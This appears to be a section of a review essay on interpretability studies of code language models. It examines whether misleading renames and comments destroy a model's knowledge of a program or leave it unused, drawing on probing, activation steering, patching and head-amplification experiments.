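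The comparison with Word2Vec is striking because BERT can use the rest of the sentence to infer a word's role, and Word2Vec can't. Still, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech can occasionally change the syntax tree, and then the probe's answer should change too. Renaming variables in code avoids this problem. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes for types became less accurate when variables were given misleading names. A model's probe score on ordinary programs can therefore overstate how much structure the same probe could recover after an edit.

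## When an edit misleads a model, is its knowledge lost or unused?

Suppose a model describes `sum_list` correctly, but calls it a function for finding the maximum after someone renames `total` to `largest`. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Never encoded.** The model never encoded the fact that the function adds up its input. It got the original right because of the name `total`.
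- **Destroyed.** The model encoded the sum in the original, but the new name destroyed that encoding or replaced it with a wrong one.
- **Unused.** The hidden states still encode the sum after the rename, but the computation that produces the answer follows the name.

Each explanation predicts different results from probes and interventions:

| Test | Never encoded | Destroyed | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
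| Probe the program with neutral names | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Probe it with the misleading name | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Copy in a hidden state from the original | can repair the answer | can repair the answer | can repair the answer |
| Strengthen what the edited run already encodes | no repair | no repair | repairs the answer |

The first test needs neutral names because a probe on the original code could succeed by detecting the name `total`. For the second, the probe's training data should include misleading names. Otherwise the probe may fail only because such names shift the hidden states in an unfamiliar way. The third test can't show whether the knowledge was lost or unused, since the copied state may also contain information about the helpful name. The fourth is the most informative intervention, provided it doesn't supply the answer itself.

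Existing probe results suggest that renaming rarely erases all of a model's knowledge of a program. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, neutral names lowered the AUROC of probes for variable roles by less than two points, and Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes were still usually right when names contradicted the types. But neither result shows what the models themselves would have answered about the same programs.

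### Steering a model back to the right type

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) argue for the third explanation. They conclude that models learn a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that it sometimes fails to activate when the code looks unusual. The most detailed results are in an earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), which tested StarCoderBase models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

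They started with real files in Python and in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional type declarations. In each file they blanked out one declared type and kept the cases that the model filled in correctly. They then applied edits one after another until the model got the type wrong, and discarded any program for which it never did. They used four kinds of edit:

- renaming a variable to an arbitrary name
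- renaming a type that the program defines, such as a class
- giving a built-in type a new name
- deleting another type declaration

In one 70-line Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's prediction from the correct `dict` to `Repository`, which it had made up.

To build a steering vector, they saved the hidden state at the last token before the prediction, for both the original program $p_i^+$ and the edited one $p_i^-$. The vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference over all $|D|$ pairs:

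$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \left(A_\ell(p_i^+) - A_\ell(p_i^-)\right)$$

where $A_\ell(p)$ is the hidden state for program $p$. Suppose the hidden states had only two numbers, and the differences for two pairs were $(2, 3)$ and $(2, -3)$. The average would be $(2, 0)$. Averaging keeps the change that the two pairs share and cancels the rest.

Lucchetti and Guha added these vectors to layers 10–14 of the smaller model and 19–23 of the larger one, while each model processed edited programs from other source files. The models had got every one of these programs wrong. The table gives the percentage that steering corrected, followed by the percentage that a random vector corrected:

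| Edit | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Delete type declarations | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Rename variables | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
| All edits | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

The vectors also worked across languages when the edit had renamed types. In the smaller model, a vector computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of these failures in Python, and a Python vector corrected 77% in TypeScript. Fine-tuning the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types was about as effective as steering, but fine-tuning wasn't tried for the other edits.

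The 2025 version extends the experiment to five models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 100 failed predictions in each test set. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edit, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the failures. Adding worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference on problems that steering could fix. When a model predicted a vague type such as `any`, which allows every kind of value, steering didn't make the prediction more precise.

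### How robust is the type mechanism?

The results for renamed types are good evidence that the models still had the information they needed. The steering vector is an average over other programs, and no type appeared more than 25 times in the data used to compute it. It can't contain the answer for a particular new program, so the model must have worked that out from the edited code.

However, renaming types leaves variable names unchanged. A variable called `config` still suggests a `dict` after a class elsewhere in the file is renamed. Steering could therefore be restoring a mechanism that predicts types from variable names, which a robust mechanism shouldn't depend on.

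Renaming the variables tests this directly, and steering the smaller model then does little better than adding a random vector. Its lead is 7 percentage points on Python and 3 on TypeScript. With 539 TypeScript programs, the standard error of that difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71 + 0.26 \times 0.74}{539}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Transfer between languages also breaks down here. The Python vector corrected 20% of the TypeScript failures, which is less than the random vector's 26%. In the larger model, steering leads by 9 points on Python and 17 on TypeScript, so some of these failures do seem to involve unused information. But most remain uncorrected in both models.

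Two explanations are plausible. The model may have encoded the type only through the variable's name, so renaming the variable removed it. Or an average vector may be poorly suited to reversing this edit. Renaming `config` removes a hint towards `dict`, while renaming `n` removes a hint towards `int`, and hints towards different types largely cancel in the average. Renaming classes may change the hidden states more uniformly, so an average can capture and reverse the change. Probing the failed programs for the correct type would help to tell these explanations apart.

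Lucchetti and Guha stopped editing a program as soon as the model got it wrong, so in many of the failures the correct type probably ranked only slightly behind the wrong one. Almost any disturbance will correct some of these answers, which would explain why the random vector succeeds too. The comparison with a random vector is therefore essential, and a corrected answer doesn't always show that a dormant mechanism has become active.

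Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models had trained on the original files, so a model may have remembered a declaration instead of inferring it. The edit may then have made the file harder to recognise, and steering could have restored the memory. Repeating the experiment on files written after the models' training would rule out memorisation.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The models can often still find the right type when unfamiliar type names mislead them. There is much less evidence that the models have a robust mechanism to fall back on when variable names are uninformative.

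### When a comment contradicts the code

Unlike a neutral name such as `__tmp0`, some names and comments contradict the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied such conflicts with 45 sets of three short Python programs. A simple set in the same style might start with this program:

```python
# Check whether the number of items is even
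def compute(items):
    return len(items) % 2 == 0
```

The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the comment. The program behaves the same, so `compute([1, 2])` still returns `True`, but the comment now suggests `False`. The third version keeps the original comment and changes the `0` to `1`, which alters the program's behaviour.

Abdelsalam and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict each program's output. They also had the models write unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the expected value. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs and the percentage of checks that the program passed:

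| Model | Output, consistent | Output, misleading text | Output, changed code | Tests, consistent | Tests, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 81.5 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 71.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 77.8 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 83.0 | 62.5 |

Misleading text raised the models' error rates on output prediction from 11–27% to 36–67%. Answers mostly changed from right to wrong. For Code Llama, the reported effect size implies that 20 right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right. Across the models and both kinds of conflict, up to 49% of answers matched what the misleading text suggested.

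These rates overstate how often this would happen in ordinary code, because a pair of programs was included only if it caused a conflict for at least one of the four models. The unit tests are also harder to judge than program outputs, which are unambiguous. A developer who writes "odd" in a comment may have made the mistake in the code rather than the comment, and a test based on the comment would then expose a real bug.

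Abdelsalam and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the conflict affects the answer. The programs in each pair have the same number of tokens, so they could copy the hidden state at any token and layer from one version to the other. They measured how far the patch moved the model's preference, in essence like this:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{before}}}$$

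Here $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two candidate answers, such as `True` and `False`. If $m$ is −2 in the misled run and +2 in the consistent run, a patch that raises it from −2 to 0 has a recovery of 0.5. These are the results for output prediction:

| Where they patched | Layer with the largest effect | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
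| A few tokens in between | about 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | about 23–26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are close to what we would expect from any model. The two prompts differ only at the changed word, so replacing its hidden state in an early layer nearly turns one prompt into the other. Replacing the last token's state in a late layer nearly copies the finished answer.

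The middle row is more informative. In one example, the model's answer depended on the hidden state at the `0` in the program's test for even numbers, although the misleading word was elsewhere. That word had altered how the model represented part of the code itself, well before the model produced an answer. Such tokens were rare, typically one per run. Their median recovery of 0.52 partly reflects the method, which counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3.

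This result is consistent with the second explanation, that the edit destroys the encoding, but doesn't establish it. The state at the `0` could contain both the false clue and the correct meaning of the test, with later layers using the false clue. Patching replaces the whole state, so it can't show whether the correct meaning survived. The patching experiments also included programs that the model still answered correctly, and didn't compare them with the ones it got wrong. Probing the middle tokens for the true result in both groups would test this more directly.

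### Correct components overruled by others

One component of a model can compute the right answer while the model still gives the wrong one, because the final scores are sums of contributions from many components. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found this in *Failure by Interference*, using a simple syntax task. They gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, unfinished calls to `print` to complete with the right number of closing parentheses. All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses. Most did badly when it needed three or four, and the four GPT-2 models always failed when it needed four.

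To find out how each attention head contributed to the token scores, they multiplied its output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into those scores. They then checked whether the head gave the correct number of parentheses a higher score than the three alternatives, and applied the same test to individual neurons.

Most of the successful components worked for only one number of parentheses. Of Code Llama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy on exactly one of the four tasks, six on two tasks and one on all four. That last head, in layer 30, was almost 100% accurate by itself, while the whole model averaged 96%, so the other components were making the model slightly worse.

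Rai and colleagues then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by 1.1 to 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on the three- and four-parenthesis tasks from 0% to about 100%. They strengthened the same heads for all four tasks, so the gain didn't come just from making longer strings of parentheses more likely. Strengthening 20 heads chosen this way lowered Code Llama's HumanEval score only slightly, from 30.5% to 29.9%.

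This is the clearest case of the third explanation, because the intervention only made existing components stronger. However, the test prompts for each task differed only in a three-digit number, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to ordinary code. The experiment also doesn't involve a behaviour-preserving edit, because a line that needs four parentheses has a different correct answer from one that needs two.

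The same kind of interference could still explain some failures after a misleading rename. Suppose a program adds 1 to a variable called `price_str`, and the model has to choose between `int` and `str`. These scores are invented:

| Contribution | `int` | `str` |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to the addition | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Heads that respond to the name | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The model answers `str`, even though some of its heads favour `int`, the correct type. Multiplying the first row by 1.5 would raise the totals to 3.3 for `int` and 3.15 for `str`, changing the answer to `int`. This would work on real renamed programs only if the model had heads that respond to operations and are mostly unaffected by names, and it isn't known whether large code models have such heads.

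If strengthening parts of a model failed to correct its answers, that would not prove that the information was missing. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable attention heads gave almost perfect results, but strengthening five more reduced accuracy to 4%. Those five were important to the task but worked at earlier tokens, so they didn't directly affect the final scores. Strengthening a component therefore may not help, even if the component matters to the task.

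### Does the signal of correct code survive an edit?

Probes can also test whether edits disturb a model's representation of a broader property, such as whether a program is correct. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, from August 2026, tests this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Like Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier study, it scores programs along a direction in the hidden states. In the results below, this direction is the average hidden state of correct programs minus that of incorrect ones.

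To obtain incorrect programs that differ from correct ones in only one respect, the researchers inserted a single bug into each correct solution, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b`. They then had a language model rewrite the buggy programs, renaming variables and changing the structure while keeping the same bug. The table compares directions found with and without these rewrites:

| Programs used to find the direction | Choosing the correct one of a pair, BigCodeBench | The same, HumanEval | Choosing one of four solutions, BigCodeBench | The same, HumanEval |
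|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions and buggy copies | 83.3% | 71.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, plus rewritten buggy copies | 81.7% | 71.1% | 19.0% | 48.5% |
| Correct solutions and a model's failed attempts | – | – | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The first two columns show results on new pairs built in the same way as those used to find the direction. Adding rewrites hardly changes the results, so the paper infers that the direction doesn't seem to depend on surface features such as names.

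This inference is weaker than it looks, because the study rewrote only the buggy programs. A model-written style therefore became a sign of incorrect code, which could have helped the direction separate the pairs. A fairer test would rewrite the correct programs too, keep the direction fixed, and check whether each program's score changes after the rewrite. The study compares average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the signal survives in any particular program, or whether the rewrites would have misled the model.

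The other results show that a direction can easily fail on unfamiliar programs. On BigCodeBench, directions that separate buggy copies from originals do worse than random guessing (25%) at choosing among four independently written solutions. Averaging the hidden state over all the program's tokens works better on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token works better on HumanEval. So if a probe fails on edited programs, the edit may have destroyed the information, or the probe may be reading the wrong direction or the wrong tokens.

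### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Hidden states can also help predict whether a model will fail. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed Qwen3-4B at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. On 444 programming tasks, the probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length explains only part of this, since the AUROC was still 0.84 after removing its linear effect. But the tasks differed in difficulty, so a probe that detected hard tasks would also do well.

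Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) avoid this problem in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* by comparing many versions of the same prompt. They changed one character, three characters or one token at random, then tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. The tests covered three models of 30 to 70 billion parameters and five programming languages. In one case, changing `otherwise,` to `otherwiseV` in a task description made DeepSeek-Coder-33B leave out a security check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside the intended folder.

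Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and vulnerability in which at least 10% of the changes affected the outcome. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code would be both working and secure, with an average AUROC of about 0.70. This is lower than Di Cicco's result, as we would expect if task difficulty had helped his probe, but the two studies also used different models and predicted different outcomes.

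The score averaged 0.753 for vulnerabilities prevented by checking the program's input, and 0.674 for those prevented by a safe setting, such as a strong encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall shape of a function before writing it, but chooses individual settings as it goes. They grouped the vulnerabilities by hand, apparently after seeing which scored highest, so the difference may be smaller on new data.

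The probes might also have learned which part of the prompt had changed. The experiment included 18 changes to each token, and a random split would divide them between the training and test sets. If most changes to a token caused failures, a probe could predict the rest by recognising that token. This can't fully explain the probes' results, because for most sensitive tokens only a few of the 18 changes had an effect. Keeping all the changes to a token in the same set would show how much it explains.

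These random changes also damage the wording of a request, whereas a behaviour-preserving edit leaves a valid program with the same meaning. The probes also predict the failure itself, so a hidden state that predicts insecure code could reflect missing knowledge, a misread instruction or a correct representation that the model doesn't use.

### Matching probe errors to wrong answers

To separate the three explanations, researchers need to know whether the probe fails on the same programs that mislead the model. None of these studies tests this for a structural property, such as a variable's type or a data-flow link, before and after a behaviour-preserving edit.

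Among the studies of code, Chen and colleagues' work on short Python programs comes closest to answering this question, because it compares the probe's answer with the model's output for each program. The model lost some answers in later layers. In another group of programs, the answer never became usable, and the model didn't settle on a wrong digit either. Taking the first hidden state from which a probe could read the answer and reinserting it close to the output corrected 22% to 38% of this second group, which suggests that the model had information it didn't use in those cases. But the probe was used to read the program's final answer, so the result doesn't show which structural knowledge the model had or lacked.

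*Physics of Language Models* (2024) makes a more direct comparison in mathematics, using a model that solves artificial word problems by computing one quantity after another. Probes read from its hidden states whether each quantity was necessary and whether the model already had what it needed to compute it. When the model's first mistake was to compute the wrong quantity, the probes usually showed the same error. They could detect some of these errors before the model wrote its first step. The model's mistakes mostly came from wrong information in its hidden states rather than from a failure to use correct information.

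The same comparison for code could start with 1,000 programs in which a model predicts a variable's type correctly. After giving each variable a misleading name, researchers would test both the model and a probe. The results might look like this invented example:

| | Model still right | Model now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the right type | 600 | 150 |
| Probe finds a wrong type | 50 | 200 |

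The probe is right for 92% of the programs that the model still gets right, but for only 43% of those it now gets wrong. The 150 failures in the top row are candidates for unused knowledge. In the other 200, the model may have lost the type or never encoded it. Probing the same programs with neutral names would help distinguish the two.

The model and the probe could still tend to err on the same programs because long or complicated programs are hard for both. Researchers could control for this by trying several misleading names in each program and checking whether the names that mislead the model also mislead the probe. The probe's training data should also include misleading names, but in programs from other repositories.

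The last step would be to intervene on both groups of failures, for example by strengthening heads that favour the right type, with randomly chosen heads as a comparison. If the third explanation is correct for the 150 programs, the intervention should fix many of them and few of the 200. If it fixes both groups equally often, the probe is probably not measuring the information the model uses. The failed predictions in Lucchetti and Guha's study would suit this test because each has a known type and an original version that the model got right.
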